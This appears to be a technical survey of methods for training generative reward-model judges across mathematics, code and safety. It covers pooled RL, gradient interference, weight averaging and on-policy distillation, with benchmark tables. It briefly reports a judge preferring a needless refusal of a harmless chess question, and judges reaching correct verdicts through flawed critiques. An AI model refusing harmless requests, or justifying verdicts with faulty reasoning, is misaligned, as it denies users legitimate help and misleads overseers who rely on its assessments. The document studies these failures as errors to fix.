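The two largest versions, each with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.2% and 81.5% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The best scalar model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8%, and GPT-4o averaged 77.7%. Differences between the starting models remained after pooled training. The version built on a reasoning model did better on RM-Bench (83.9% to 79.1%), while the version built on an ordinary chat model did better on RMB (73.0% to 69.8%).

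Chen and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| RL only | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| RL, rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| RL, rubrics, sorting into two types | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
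| Full method, with imitation first | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Plain RL on the pooled data accounts for most of the improvement. Sorting the requests raised accuracy on reasoning by 2.1 points and lowered it on chat by 0.7. The imitation stage raised accuracy on chat by 3.0 points and lowered it on reasoning by 1.1.

Some questions don't fit neatly under either "chat" or "reasoning". In one of the paper's examples, the judge labels a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease as chat, although the answer depends on medical facts. The judge compensates by giving accuracy the largest weight in its rubric, 40%, and then finds that one answer lists symptoms that are not typical of the disease. The paracetamol question is harder to place. The judge would calculate the dose if it labeled the question "reasoning", but it might neglect the warning. A "chat" rubric could include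 both, but the judge might then never calculate the dose.

### Mix-GRM: broad and deep reasoning

In *Beyond Length Scaling* (March 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues use training examples to teach their judge, Mix-GRM, which of two reasoning styles to use. For the broad style, they sample several judgements of the same pair of answers and merge them into one that covers more criteria. For the deep style, a model first solves the task, then uses its solution to judge the answers on a few criteria, usually three at most.

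They built 9,000 training examples, using the broad style for tasks that depend on preference and the deep style for tasks with a correct answer. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model imitated these examples and then trained with GRPO on 21,000 more pairs, with a reward for the verdict alone. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained judges that used one style for everything, and one that used ordinary unstructured reasoning. The table gives their accuracy on preference and correctness tasks from five benchmarks:

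| Reasoning style | Preference, before RL | Correctness, before RL | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Broad only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Deep only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Matched to the task | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Before RL, the broad style helped on preference tasks and hurt on correctness tasks, while the deep style did the reverse. RL removed the deep style's disadvantage on preference tasks, but the broad style stayed almost five points behind unstructured reasoning on correctness. In a chemistry example, the broad judge preferred a detailed answer based on an unworkable reaction, while the deep judge worked out the right reaction first. But on a question in Japanese, the deep judge focused on historical content and missed that one answer was in English.

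Mix-GRM used the intended style on 73% of test items after imitation and on 95% after RL, even though the reward depended only on the verdict. Pooled training can thus teach a judge which style suits which task. Longer judgements do not explain the gain, since Mix-GRM averaged 731 tokens and the broad-only judge averaged 824. Zhang and colleagues warn that dividing the styles so sharply may make the judge rigid on tasks that need both, such as judging a research report that has to be logically sound and well written.

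### How one domain's training can undo another's

Choosing a different procedure for each domain does not give each domain its own weights. Every training step changes weights that all the domains share. Su and colleagues use a standard formula to describe what one step on pooled data does to the loss in a single domain, e:

change in loss of e ≈ −η [λₑ‖gₑ‖² + Σ λ_d (gₑ · g_d)], summing over every other domain d

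Here η is the step size and λ is a domain's share of the joint loss. The gradient g points in the direction that raises a domain's loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The first term is the progress that domain e makes from its own data. The second depends on the dot product of its gradient with each of the other domains' gradients. Two domains help each other when their gradients point in similar directions, which makes the product positive, and hinder each other when the directions are opposing and the product is negative.

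Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the mathematics loss is (2, 1), and the step size is 0.01. One step on mathematics alone would lower the mathematics loss by 0.05. The table shows what happens when a second domain supplies half of the joint loss.

| Second domain | Gradient | Dot product with mathematics | Change in mathematics loss | Change in second domain's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
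| Code | (1, 2) | 4 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| An unrelated domain | (1, −2) | 0 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Safety | (−4, 2) | −6 | +0.005 | −0.070 |

The dot product of the mathematics and safety gradients is 2 × (−4) + 1 × 2 = −6, which outweighs the 5 that mathematics contributes from its own gradient. The mathematics loss therefore rises while the joint loss falls, and a developer who watched only the joint loss would miss the rise. Raising the share of mathematics to 0.6 would lower the mathematics loss by 0.006 and the safety loss by 0.044.

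The unrelated domain slows learning in mathematics too, although the gradients do not conflict. It takes up half of the step, so the reward model progresses half as far on mathematics. Longer training can make up for this dilution, but it would not remove a conflict between gradients.

### Right verdicts from faulty critiques

A reward based only on the verdict does not show which part of a critique was wrong. Su and colleagues give an example from a judge trained on pooled mathematics, code and safety data. A user asks for the best way of "destroying my opponent in chess". One answer declines and recommends sportsmanship, while the other advises controlling the centre, developing the pieces and attacking. The judge correctly notes that the second answer is practical, but it treats "destroy" as a sign of bad intent and prefers the refusal. If this happened during training, GRPO would discourage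 the whole critique, including the accurate remark.

Judges also often reach the right verdict with a bad critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators. The critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Models solving mathematics problems, by contrast, very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. The researchers attribute the difference to guessing, which is much easier with two possible verdicts than with a mathematics answer.

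A judge can also be accurate for superficial reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini picked the right answer. But o3 checked the lengths and found that the other answer never named the product, while o3-mini relied on the heading "Under 100 Characters" and the use of emoji. Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini gave far fewer of the reasons human experts gave.

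The same researchers then trained a judge with GRPO on a reward that multiplies the verdict's score by a score for how well the judge's reasons match the experts', so a correct verdict with none of the experts' reasons scores zero. This judge reached 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, about three and seven points higher, respectively, than judges trained on verdicts alone. The method needs reasons written by people, which most preference datasets lack, so a developer who pools data from many sources will usually have only verdicts for much of it.

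Su and colleagues argue that verdict-only rewards also make interference harder to control. Suppose the judge learns to penalize aggressive wording because doing so earns rewards on safety pairs. A verdict-only reward doesn't directly show where this habit stops being useful, so the judge has to infer that from which whole critiques happened to succeed or fail.

### Adding domains to the pool

Su and colleagues tested pooled training by starting with mathematics data, then adding code and then safety. Their judge was a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives its accuracy on RewardBench and its average over four test sets per domain, including RewardBench.

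| Training data | RewardBench: maths | Code | Safety | Four-set average: maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.58 | 86.79 | 71.89 | 73.70 | 62.93 | 59.91 |
| Mathematics | 96.42 | 91.57 | 68.92 | 83.87 | 68.57 | 56.25 |
| Mathematics, code | 93.96 | 93.39 | 67.97 | 84.71 | 70.50 | 55.73 |
| Mathematics, code, safety | 92.62 | 93.80 | 82.16 | 81.76 | 71.75 | 75.15 |

On RewardBench, mathematics accuracy fell each time another domain was added to the training pool, while code accuracy kept rising. Safety accuracy fell until the pool included safety data. But RewardBench has only 447 mathematics pairs, so the drop in mathematics accuracy amounts to 11 pairs after adding code and six after adding safety.

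On the broader averages, however, adding code raised mathematics accuracy by 0.8 points. Only adding safety lowered it, by about three points. This fits the view that code and mathematics need similar checking and safety needs a different kind. Dilution may also have contributed to the drop, since mathematics made up only a third of the final pool.

Separately trained specialists averaged 86.91% on mathematics, 74.05% on code and 76.38% on safety, ahead of the pooled judge in every domain. About three points of the five-point gap on mathematics must have a cause other than interference between domains. In the pooling experiment, the judge trained on mathematics alone reached only 83.87%, three points below the mathematics specialist, though neither model had learned from a second domain.

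Su and colleagues repeated the full comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model and found a larger gap. Across 16 test sets, the starting model averaged 66.3%, the pooled judge 71.5%, and the specialists, each tested in its own domain, 77.4%. On safety, pooled training raised accuracy on RewardBench from 82.6% to 92.2% but lowered it on RMB from 78.4% to 72.2%. RMB has more than 7,000 safety pairs, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The safety specialist scored 79.0% on the same pairs, which suggests that the safety data alone did not cause the drop.

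### Evidence from training policies

Research on policies gives a more favourable view of pooling. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and the use of tools by agents, all with verifiable rewards. It compared one pooled run with five specialists:

| Test | Specialist for that domain | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|
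| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 70.42 | 73.39 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench v6) | 58.86 | 56.57 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 53.79 | 53.62 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 59.52 | 61.22 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 59.14 | 60.74 |

The pooled model matched or beat the specialists in every domain except code. Training on mathematics, code or science alone also tended to improve results in the other two. Pooling took 58.3% of the GPU time needed to train the five specialists and distil them into one model.

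Pooled training severely weakened the model's ability to verify the steps of its own reasoning, even though its final answers held up. This loss matters more for a judge than for a policy, because a judge has to find the faulty step in someone else's reasoning.

The Chinese company MiniMax chose pooling for its much larger M2 models. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), RL on agent tasks alone risks making a model lose general knowledge and reasoning ability, while training on one domain after another means that gains in the latest domain can erode earlier ones. MiniMax therefore mixes reasoning, code, agent and general tasks at every stage, starting with more reasoning and general data and later shifting towards agents and code. The report gives no comparison figures, so it is better evidence that MiniMax found pooling workable than of how much pooling helps.

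Other work on policies supports part of MiniMax's concern about training on domains in sequence. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that domains can affect each other unequally and that training order matters. But in the Omni-Thinker experiments, training on domains in a well-chosen order did better than pooling them.

*One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) found clearer harm from pooling. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, code, chat and instruction following together scored lower than separately trained models in every domain, though only slightly lower in code. With a 30-billion-parameter model, pooled GRPO improved mathematics and chat but lowered the code score from 33.1% to 26.0%.

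Lin and colleagues also show that the gradient formula can miss interference because it compares gradients at a single point in training, while the weights move after every step. Two gradients can be almost perpendicular at that point, with a dot product near zero, and the next update can still reverse part of the last one. For example, a mathematics update might make a faulty step in a calculation less likely, and a chat update might then make it more likely again.

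To measure this, they recorded how much each update changed the log-probability of individual tokens. They looked at tokens that a mathematics update made less likely and a later chat update made more likely. These reversals had a correlation of 0.40 with later damage to mathematics performance (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69), compared with −0.19 for a measure based on gradients at a single point. Reversals therefore probably explain some of the damage, but it is unclear how much.

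Their remedy gives one domain the largest weight at each step and discourages reversals in that domain. With the 30-billion-parameter model, it raised the average over the four domains from 43.0% to 48.2%, and the code score to 45.3%. Instruction following ended slightly below its level before training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a small KL penalty averaged 37.0%, close to the new method's 37.4% and above plain GRPO's 35.1%, but the penalty hardly helped the larger model.

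### Domains, rewards or the task of judging

The choice of domains explains some of the disagreement. Pooling worked well where most tasks involved step-by-step reasoning, and it caused more problems when the mixture included safety or open-ended chat. But the choice of domains doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because pooling helped instruction following in *To Mix or To Merge* and hurt it in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

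Mixing reward types may matter too. All the rewards in *To Mix or To Merge* were verifiable, while Lin and colleagues' study of reversals used a verifier for mathematics and a scalar reward model for chat. Training on noisy or biased chat rewards could make the policy worse at mathematics. *CARE-RL* (2026) addresses both problems by training a GRM to give better rewards for tasks without checkable answers and by adjusting updates to protect earlier skills. The combination improved overall performance on mathematics, chat and instruction following with two starting models. Mixed reward types cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Su and colleagues saw mathematics performance decline even with the same verdict rule in all three domains.

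Interference may also affect judging more than answering. A judge can often earn its reward with a poor critique, so its verdicts may stay accurate during training while its checking gets worse. The evidence is indirect because the studies of judges and policies used different starting models, data and domains, and the policy in *To Mix or To Merge* had first learned from 14 million worked examples. A fair test would train a judge and a policy from the same model on the same domains, then compare each with its own specialists.

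The benchmark results for RM-R1 and Mix-GRM come mainly from comparisons with other generalists, so they do not show whether a generalist judges mathematics or safety as well as a specialist trained on the same data. To find out, a developer can train small judges on each domain alone and on each pair of domains, with equal numbers of steps per domain, and test them all on every domain. If performance on mathematics drops only when safety data is included, the developer can change the proportions of the training data or train the safety judge separately.

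## Training specialists first and combining them

A judge trained on pooled data learns every domain with the same weights, so progress in one can undo progress in another. A developer can instead train a separate specialist for each domain, then combine them into one reward model. This takes several training runs, but only one judge has to run while the policy trains. To combine the specialists, the developer can average their weights or train a new model to imitate their judgments.

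### Averaging weights

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) trained several scalar reward models from one pretrained language model and averaged their weights to make a single model. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, whereas an ensemble has to run them all and average their scores.

Averaging weights does not work for arbitrary networks. Suppose a network computes the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so it also computes the absolute value. In each position, one network multiplies x by 1 and the other by −1, so the averaged network multiplies x by 0 and always outputs 0.

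Ramé and colleagues avoid this problem by starting every reward model from the same pretrained weights, which keeps the fine-tuned models close enough to average. They also train the scoring layer briefly on its own first, so that every run starts with a sensible one. Under these conditions they observed a property called linear mode connectivity:

accuracy of the merged model ≥ (1 − λ) × accuracy of model 1 + λ × accuracy of model 2

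Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to model 2. The models also have to differ for averaging to help, so the runs use different learning rates, data orders and starting checkpoints.

In a summarization experiment, a policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Averaging also made the reward model less sensitive to wrong labels, because each run memorises them differently while all runs share the useful patterns.

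All the models in WARM were trained on the same preference data, so the experiment shows that averaging can make one kind of judge more reliable. The inequality guarantees little for specialists. Suppose a mathematics judge scores 90% on mathematics and 60% on safety, and a safety judge scores the reverse. An equal average of the two could satisfy the inequality with 75% on both, 15 points below each specialist's score in its own field.

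The closest evidence on merging different skills comes from policies. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) merged three specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following, all trained from the same 3-billion-parameter model. A plain average kept 32.9% of the specialists' gain over that model. One likely reason is that averaging three models keeps only a third of the change each one learned. Task arithmetic, which adds the three changes with a chosen scaling factor, kept 71.7%. Mixed-domain RL achieved 49.3% of that gain.

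Neither kind of merging can be applied directly to a scalar reward model and a GRM, because their last layers differ in size. The scalar model's last layer turns an internal representation into one number, while the GRM's gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. If the representation has 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the first layer has 4,000 weights and the second has 400 million, so their weights can't be paired up. If the two models share a base model, a developer could average the layers below. But each last layer would then receive representations it was not trained on, and the WARM results provide no evidence that it would still work.

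### Distilling three judges into one

Distillation does not require matching weights, because the student learns from the specialists' outputs. In RM-OPD, Su and colleagues use GRPO to train three generative specialists, one each for mathematics, code and safety, on about 25,000 labelled pairs per domain. They then freeze the specialists and start a student from the same base model.

The student reads a prompt with two answers and writes a judgement. The training program passes that judgement to the specialist for the pair's domain. The specialist writes nothing itself. It calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens, given everything before that token. The training signal is:

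signal for a token = log(specialist's probability) − log(student's probability)

In one of the test cases, an answer wrongly rewrites r² + rs + s² as (r + s)². Suppose the student has just written "This factorisation is", and the two models assign these probabilities to the next word:

| Next word | Student | Specialist | Signal if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "valid" | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
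| "invalid" | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.98 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

If the student writes "valid", training makes that word less likely at this point. GRPO would instead give every token in the judgement the same credit.

The average signal, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.78. Its negative is the reverse KL divergence from the student to the specialist, which RM-OPD minimizes. This divergence heavily penalizes the student for generating text to which the specialist assigns low probability, and penalizes it less for leaving out some of the phrasings the specialist might have used. That suits a judge, which needs only one sound way of reaching its verdict.

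This is on-policy distillation, because the student trains on text it wrote itself. In offline distillation, the student would imitate judgements written by the specialists. It would not train on continuing from its own mistakes, and an early mistake could lead it into text unlike anything in its training data.

The preference labels train only the specialists. In this second stage, the student trains only on the specialists' probabilities, so if a specialist is confidently wrong, the student learns the same error.

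Su and colleagues also give each specialist a short list of criteria that the student never sees. The mathematics specialist must work the problem out before comparing the answers, the code specialist must mentally run the code on edge cases, and the safety specialist must not assume that refusing is safer. These instructions change the specialist's probabilities, and the student learns to judge as if it had read the criteria too. After training, the student therefore works from a plain prompt and needs no domain label.

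### Giving each domain an equal share

The training loss averages over tokens, so a domain with longer judgements has more influence on the student. Each batch contains equal numbers of mathematics, code and safety prompts, but mathematics produces 63.28% of the tokens. Su and colleagues correct this by weighting each token by its domain's target share divided by its actual share. With equal targets of one third, the weights are:

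| Domain | Share of tokens | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 63.28% | 0.53 | 33.3% |
| Code | 21.96% | 1.52 | 33.3% |
| Safety | 14.76% | 2.26 | 33.3% |

A safety token therefore counts more than four times as much as a mathematics token. The weights average 1 across all tokens, so the loss keeps its overall scale.

The program calculates the weights separately for each small group of judgements it processes together. If a group contains only one domain, every judgement in it gets a weight of 1. Such groups are probably common because the judgements are thousands of tokens long, and the balance over a whole batch is only approximate.

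### What the merged judge gained

Su and colleagues compared the judges on 12 test sets, four for each domain. All the judges in this table started from the 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1:

| Judge | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.70 | 62.93 | 59.91 | 65.51 |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 86.91 | 74.05 | 76.38 | 79.11 |
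| Mixed-domain RL | 81.76 | 71.75 | 75.15 | 76.22 |
| RM-OPD | 86.02 | 73.85 | 78.60 | 79.49 |
| RM-OPD without reweighting | 86.11 | 70.42 | 76.13 | 77.55 |

RM-OPD beat mixed-domain RL in every domain, with the largest gap in mathematics, where pooled training had hurt performance the most. It came within a point of the mathematics and code specialists and beat the safety specialist by more than two points.

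Su and colleagues see the student's lead over the safety specialist as a sign that skills from one domain help in another. A simpler explanation is that the student learned from specialists that had criteria in their prompts, while the specialists' scores in the table come from the plain prompt. Removing the criteria lowers the student's average by 1.70 points, to about 77.8, which is below the specialists' average.

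The criteria also complicate the comparison with mixed-domain RL, because the pooled judge never had them. RM-OPD scores 3.27 points higher than the pooled judge. Dropping the criteria lowers RM-OPD's score by 1.70 points, and dropping the reweighting lowers it by 1.94. Su and colleagues report no version that drops both, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from distillation itself. The criteria also lengthened the average judgement from 3,488 tokens to 4,395, and some of the improvement may come from the extra checking.

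The evidence for reweighting is stronger for safety than for code. Accuracy was higher with reweighting on all four safety test sets. On code, most of the 3.43-point gain comes from JudgeBench, where the 9.59-point difference is seven of 73 pairs. On the largest code test, with 8,866 examples, accuracy was almost the same with reweighting (71.27%) as without it (71.42%).

Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the RM-OPD student averaged 75.41% across 16 test sets, below the specialists' 77.41% but above the 71.45% of the pooled judge trained with mixed-domain RL. The student kept 82% of the specialists' gain over the starting model, while the pooled judge kept 46%.

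Distillation also recovered little of the accuracy that model had lost on RMB's safety pairs. Pooled training had lowered it from 78.38% to 72.18%, and RM-OPD reached only 73.85%. The safety specialist had kept the untrained model's accuracy on these pairs, so the loss must have occurred while the student was learning from all three specialists or because the distillation prompts didn't transfer that skill.

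Su and colleagues also tested the DeepSeek-based judges on tasks outside the three training domains:

| Test | Mixed-domain RL | RM-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 58.14 | 60.98 |
| Creative writing, best of several answers (RMB) | 47.02 | 52.32 |
| Professional writing, best of several answers (RMB) | 45.95 | 52.70 |
| Creative writing, pairs (RMB) | 67.72 | 64.96 |

RM-OPD did better on three of the four tests. With creative writing, the result depended on the form of the test. RM-OPD was better at picking the best text from a list but worse at comparing pairs.

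Three published example judgements give an idea of what the student learned. In one, the pooled judge accepted the false factorisation because the solution was shorter, while the RM-OPD judge expanded the brackets and found the error. In another, the RM-OPD judge recognised that a question about "destroying" a chess opponent was harmless.

In the third case, a function should multiply a number's odd digits and return 0 if there are none. One answer returns 0 whenever the product is 1, so it fails for the number 1. The RM-OPD judge found this failure, which the pooled judge had missed. But it also wrote that the code works for 11, where the product is also 1 and the code fails in the same way. Scoring every token against a specialist evidently doesn't prevent a judge from reaching the right verdict with a faulty critique.

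### Which teachers can take part

RM-OPD needs the specialist's probability for each token the student writes. A scalar specialist does not produce these probabilities, so it cannot be a teacher. A commercial model cannot be one either if its provider returns only text. A developer with a good scalar mathematics model could use it to label pairs, train a generative specialist on those labels and then distil that specialist. This adds a training run, and the generative specialist may be less accurate than the scalar model.

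The teachers and student in Su and colleagues' work also share a base model, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a format for judgements. The student and teacher must split text the same way because the method compares their probabilities token by token. Sharing a base model may matter too.

*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of teacher for student models that solve mathematics problems. The students had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. For each size, one teacher was an RL-trained model of the same size, and the other was a larger model with higher benchmark scores. The students improved substantially with the RL-trained teachers and very little with the larger ones.

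Part of the difference was in how well the training signals worked together. Each token's signal produces a gradient, and gradients that point in opposing directions cancel. Hong and colleagues measure this as follows:

coherence = squared length of the average gradient / average squared length of the gradients

For two gradients of (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1) and the coherence is 1/10. Two identical gradients would have a coherence of 1. A large disagreement between student and teacher can therefore produce a small update. The RL-trained teachers tended to disagree most strongly with the student at the start of sentences and on decisions about how to proceed, while the larger teachers' strongest disagreements were more often on technical details within sentences.

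As a weak student copies the teacher's local habits, it may also start to write longer or stranger text that it can't continue sensibly. The teacher then has to score text that no sensible judge would produce. Hong and colleagues found that distilling offline first could prevent this, even when that step barely improved the student's accuracy by itself. Su and colleagues' students didn't need this step, perhaps because they started from the same models as their teachers.

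Su and colleagues' results all come from 7-billion-parameter judges in three domains. They tested the judges only on benchmarks and did not use them to train a policy. Because a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs only loosely predicts how good the resulting policy will be, it is unknown whether RM-OPD's gains would carry over to policy training.

### DeepSeek-V4: merging policies

DeepSeek-AI's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same two stages at a far larger scale, but with policies instead of judges. DeepSeek trained specialists for fields such as mathematics, code, agent tasks and instruction following, with separate versions for different amounts of reasoning. It then distilled more than ten of them into one model. This distillation replaced the mixed-domain RL that DeepSeek used for its previous model. The largest student has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion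 are active per token.

The loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KL divergences from the student to the specialists, with each specialist supervising the tasks in its specialty. DeepSeek calculates each divergence over the whole vocabulary, whereas RM-OPD uses only the token the student sampled. In the factorisation example, RM-OPD's signal would be −1.79, +0.98 or 0, depending on the word sampled. DeepSeek found that single-token estimates often made training unstable.

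The full calculation takes a lot of computing resources because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek stores each specialist's last internal representation and recomputes the probabilities from it when needed. It also sorts the training examples by specialist so that it loads each specialist's output layer only once per batch.

*DeepSeek-V4* uses rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, it replaces scalar reward models with a GRM that scores answers against rubrics. The policy itself serves as the GRM, and RL trains it to write and judge answers together.

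Using one model as both policy and judge lets the judge use everything the policy learns about reasoning, and it removes the need to train a second model. However, a misconception that leads the model to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer when judging.

DeepSeek reports that the approach gives robust scores and needs few human annotations, but the main results measure the finished policy on knowledge, reasoning, long documents and agent tasks. They don't test the model separately as a judge, compare the GRM with a scalar model or an independent judge, or show whether the judging ability survived the final distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* is therefore good evidence that a developer can merge many specialist policies at scale, but it provides little evidence about merging reward models.

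### Uneven progress between domains

Gao and colleagues studied why a student can fall short of its specialists even when every prompt goes to the right specialist. They first trained their policies on worked examples from all three domains, then trained each specialist with RL in its own domain. The last column of the table gives the share of the specialists' average gain that each method kept.

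| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Average | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 | 0% |
| Specialists | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 | 100% |
| Mixed-domain RL | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 | 49.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 30.46 | 71.7% |
| Plain distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 | 35.6% |
| Open-MOPD | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 | 83.4% |

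Plain distillation did worse than mixed-domain RL, and instruction following improved least relative to its specialist. When Gao and colleagues distilled each specialist into a separate student, the three students together kept 88.0% of the gain. Most of the loss therefore came from combining the three specialists.

One possible cause was that the specialists disagreed. To test this, the researchers compared the probabilities that all three assigned to the same tokens. Only 0.62% of tokens showed strong disagreement, defined as the highest probability being more than about 2.7 times the lowest. Leaving out the most disputed tokens lowered the student's score by 0.52 to 0.75 points. Conflict between these specialists was evidently a minor problem, though specialists in safety and mathematics might disagree more.

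The main cause was an extreme version of the imbalance in RM-OPD. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the total but produced only 0.99% of the tokens, because their answers averaged 409 tokens, while answers for mathematics and code averaged about 10,500. Giving each domain an equal share of the token weight raised the average score by 1.17 points, almost entirely because the instruction-following score improved.

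Equal token shares do not keep the domains balanced for long, because a domain's influence also depends on the size of its signals. These signals shrink as the student approaches the specialist, faster in some domains than in others. Within 25 steps, instruction following's share of the total update fell from 48.7% to about 9%, while code's share rose from 39.6% to 63.8%.

Trying to correct this by dividing each domain's signals by their average size backfires, because small signals usually mean that the student has already learned the domain. The division gives that domain more weight, which shrinks its signals further and raises its weight again. In one run, this loop made training collapse at step 74. Open-MOPD instead gives more weight to the domains with the largest signals, where the student still has the most to learn.

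Developers often update the student several times on one batch of text to save computation. The stored student probabilities are out of date after the first update, so Open-MOPD recalculates them before each further update. The specialists don't change, so their probabilities can be reused.

RM-OPD already equalises the token shares and uses the student's current probabilities, but it does not adjust for how much the student still has to learn in each domain. Such an adjustment might help with losses like the one on RMB's safety pairs. Nobody has yet reported testing it on judges.

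Task arithmetic came within 0.8 points of Open-MOPD without any further training, and it did slightly better on code. The specialists in RM-OPD share a base model and an output format, so a developer could merge their weights in the same way. Su and colleagues did not include this comparison, which would take little compute to run before trying distillation.

### Beyond the training data

A student can match its specialists on familiar tasks but fall short of them on others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, first showed this with a small model and artificial arithmetic problems. The specialist trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and the student learned from it on the same range. The student improved 93 to 96% as much as the specialist had on those problems, but only 76 to 86% as much on problems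 with 15 to 17 operations.

With Qwen3-8B and real mathematics problems, the students kept 97.1% of their specialists' scores on tests similar to the training data. On harder competition problems, they scored 8.56 points below their starting model. The specialists had lost 11.43 points on these problems, which might explain the students' loss. But a student taught by the larger Qwen3-32B, which was better than the student on most tests, still lost 2.96 points.

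Across several mixtures of training data, mixed-domain RL lowered scores on the harder problems by 15.73 points, while distillation from several specialists lowered them by 11.18. Wang and colleagues found that distillation changes the weights less than RL does, which may explain the difference, though they did not establish that it does.

Broader training data helped considerably. When 10% of the prompts came from a more varied set of mathematics problems, the student taught by Qwen3-32B scored higher than its starting model on all five tests. Adding prompts from other fields, with the original model as the teacher for those prompts, also helped. With coding prompts added this way, one student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 60.83% to 67.50%, higher than both its starting model and its specialist, while its score on grade-school mathematics fell by 0.18 points. For a judge, the equivalent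 would be to add chat or creative-writing pairs and have the base model score the judgements on them.

Tasks that need two skills at once were harder still. Wang and colleagues distilled one teacher for code and another for long documents into a single student, which improved on separate tests of each skill. But on questions about long pieces of code, the student scored 44%, the same as before training, while the two teachers scored 50% and 58%. The student also remained well below the best teacher in two other combinations of skills.

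The paracetamol question also requires the judge to check both a calculation and a safety warning. RM-OPD sends each judgement to a single specialist for scoring, so the student may learn to neglect the warning if that is the mathematics specialist, or to skip the arithmetic if it is the safety specialist. Su and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest letting several specialists share the scoring of such prompts. Their tests assign every pair to one domain, so a developer who expects mixed requests would need to collect labelled mixed pairs to measure how often the merged judge gets them wrong.

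## Dividing computation between training and judging

A developer can improve a reward model before policy training by giving it more data, more training or a larger base model. During policy training, the developer can instead have the reward model write longer judgements or judge each answer several times. Training the reward model uses computation once, but judging uses it again for every answer the policy writes.

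### Adding up repeated judgements

A scalar model always gives the same answer the same score, so running it again doesn't help. A GRM samples its text, so each run can produce different principles and different scores. With DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues sample several judgements and add up the scores for each answer. They shuffle the answers before each sample to avoid favouring one position.

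Suppose a judge scores two answers to the train question three times. The short correct answer gets 7, 6 and 8, and the polished wrong one gets 7, 7 and 5. The first judgement is a tie and the second favours the wrong answer, but the correct answer has the higher total, 21 to 19.

Adding scores also makes ties rarer, since eight marks from 1 to 10 can total anything from 8 to 80. It reduces noise too. If an answer's mark varies between samples with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of eight independent marks has a standard deviation of about 0.35. The lower noise helps with GRPO, which can turn a chance difference of one mark into a large advantage.

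The 2025 results for DeepSeek-GRM, averaged over four benchmarks, were:

| Judgements per item | Adding all scores | Adding scores chosen by a meta reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain came from the first eight samples. The starting score of 67.9 is for one randomly sampled judgement. A single judgement scored 69.9 when the judge always chose the most probable next token, and using 32 samples scored only 1.1 points higher than that.

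Repeated judging reduces random errors but not consistent ones. The majority of nine independent judgements about a pair is right 73% of the time if each judgement has a 60% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance. On code, where DeepSeek-GRM was close to guessing, its accuracy was 50.1% with one judgement and 49.9% with 32.

### A scalar model that selects judgements

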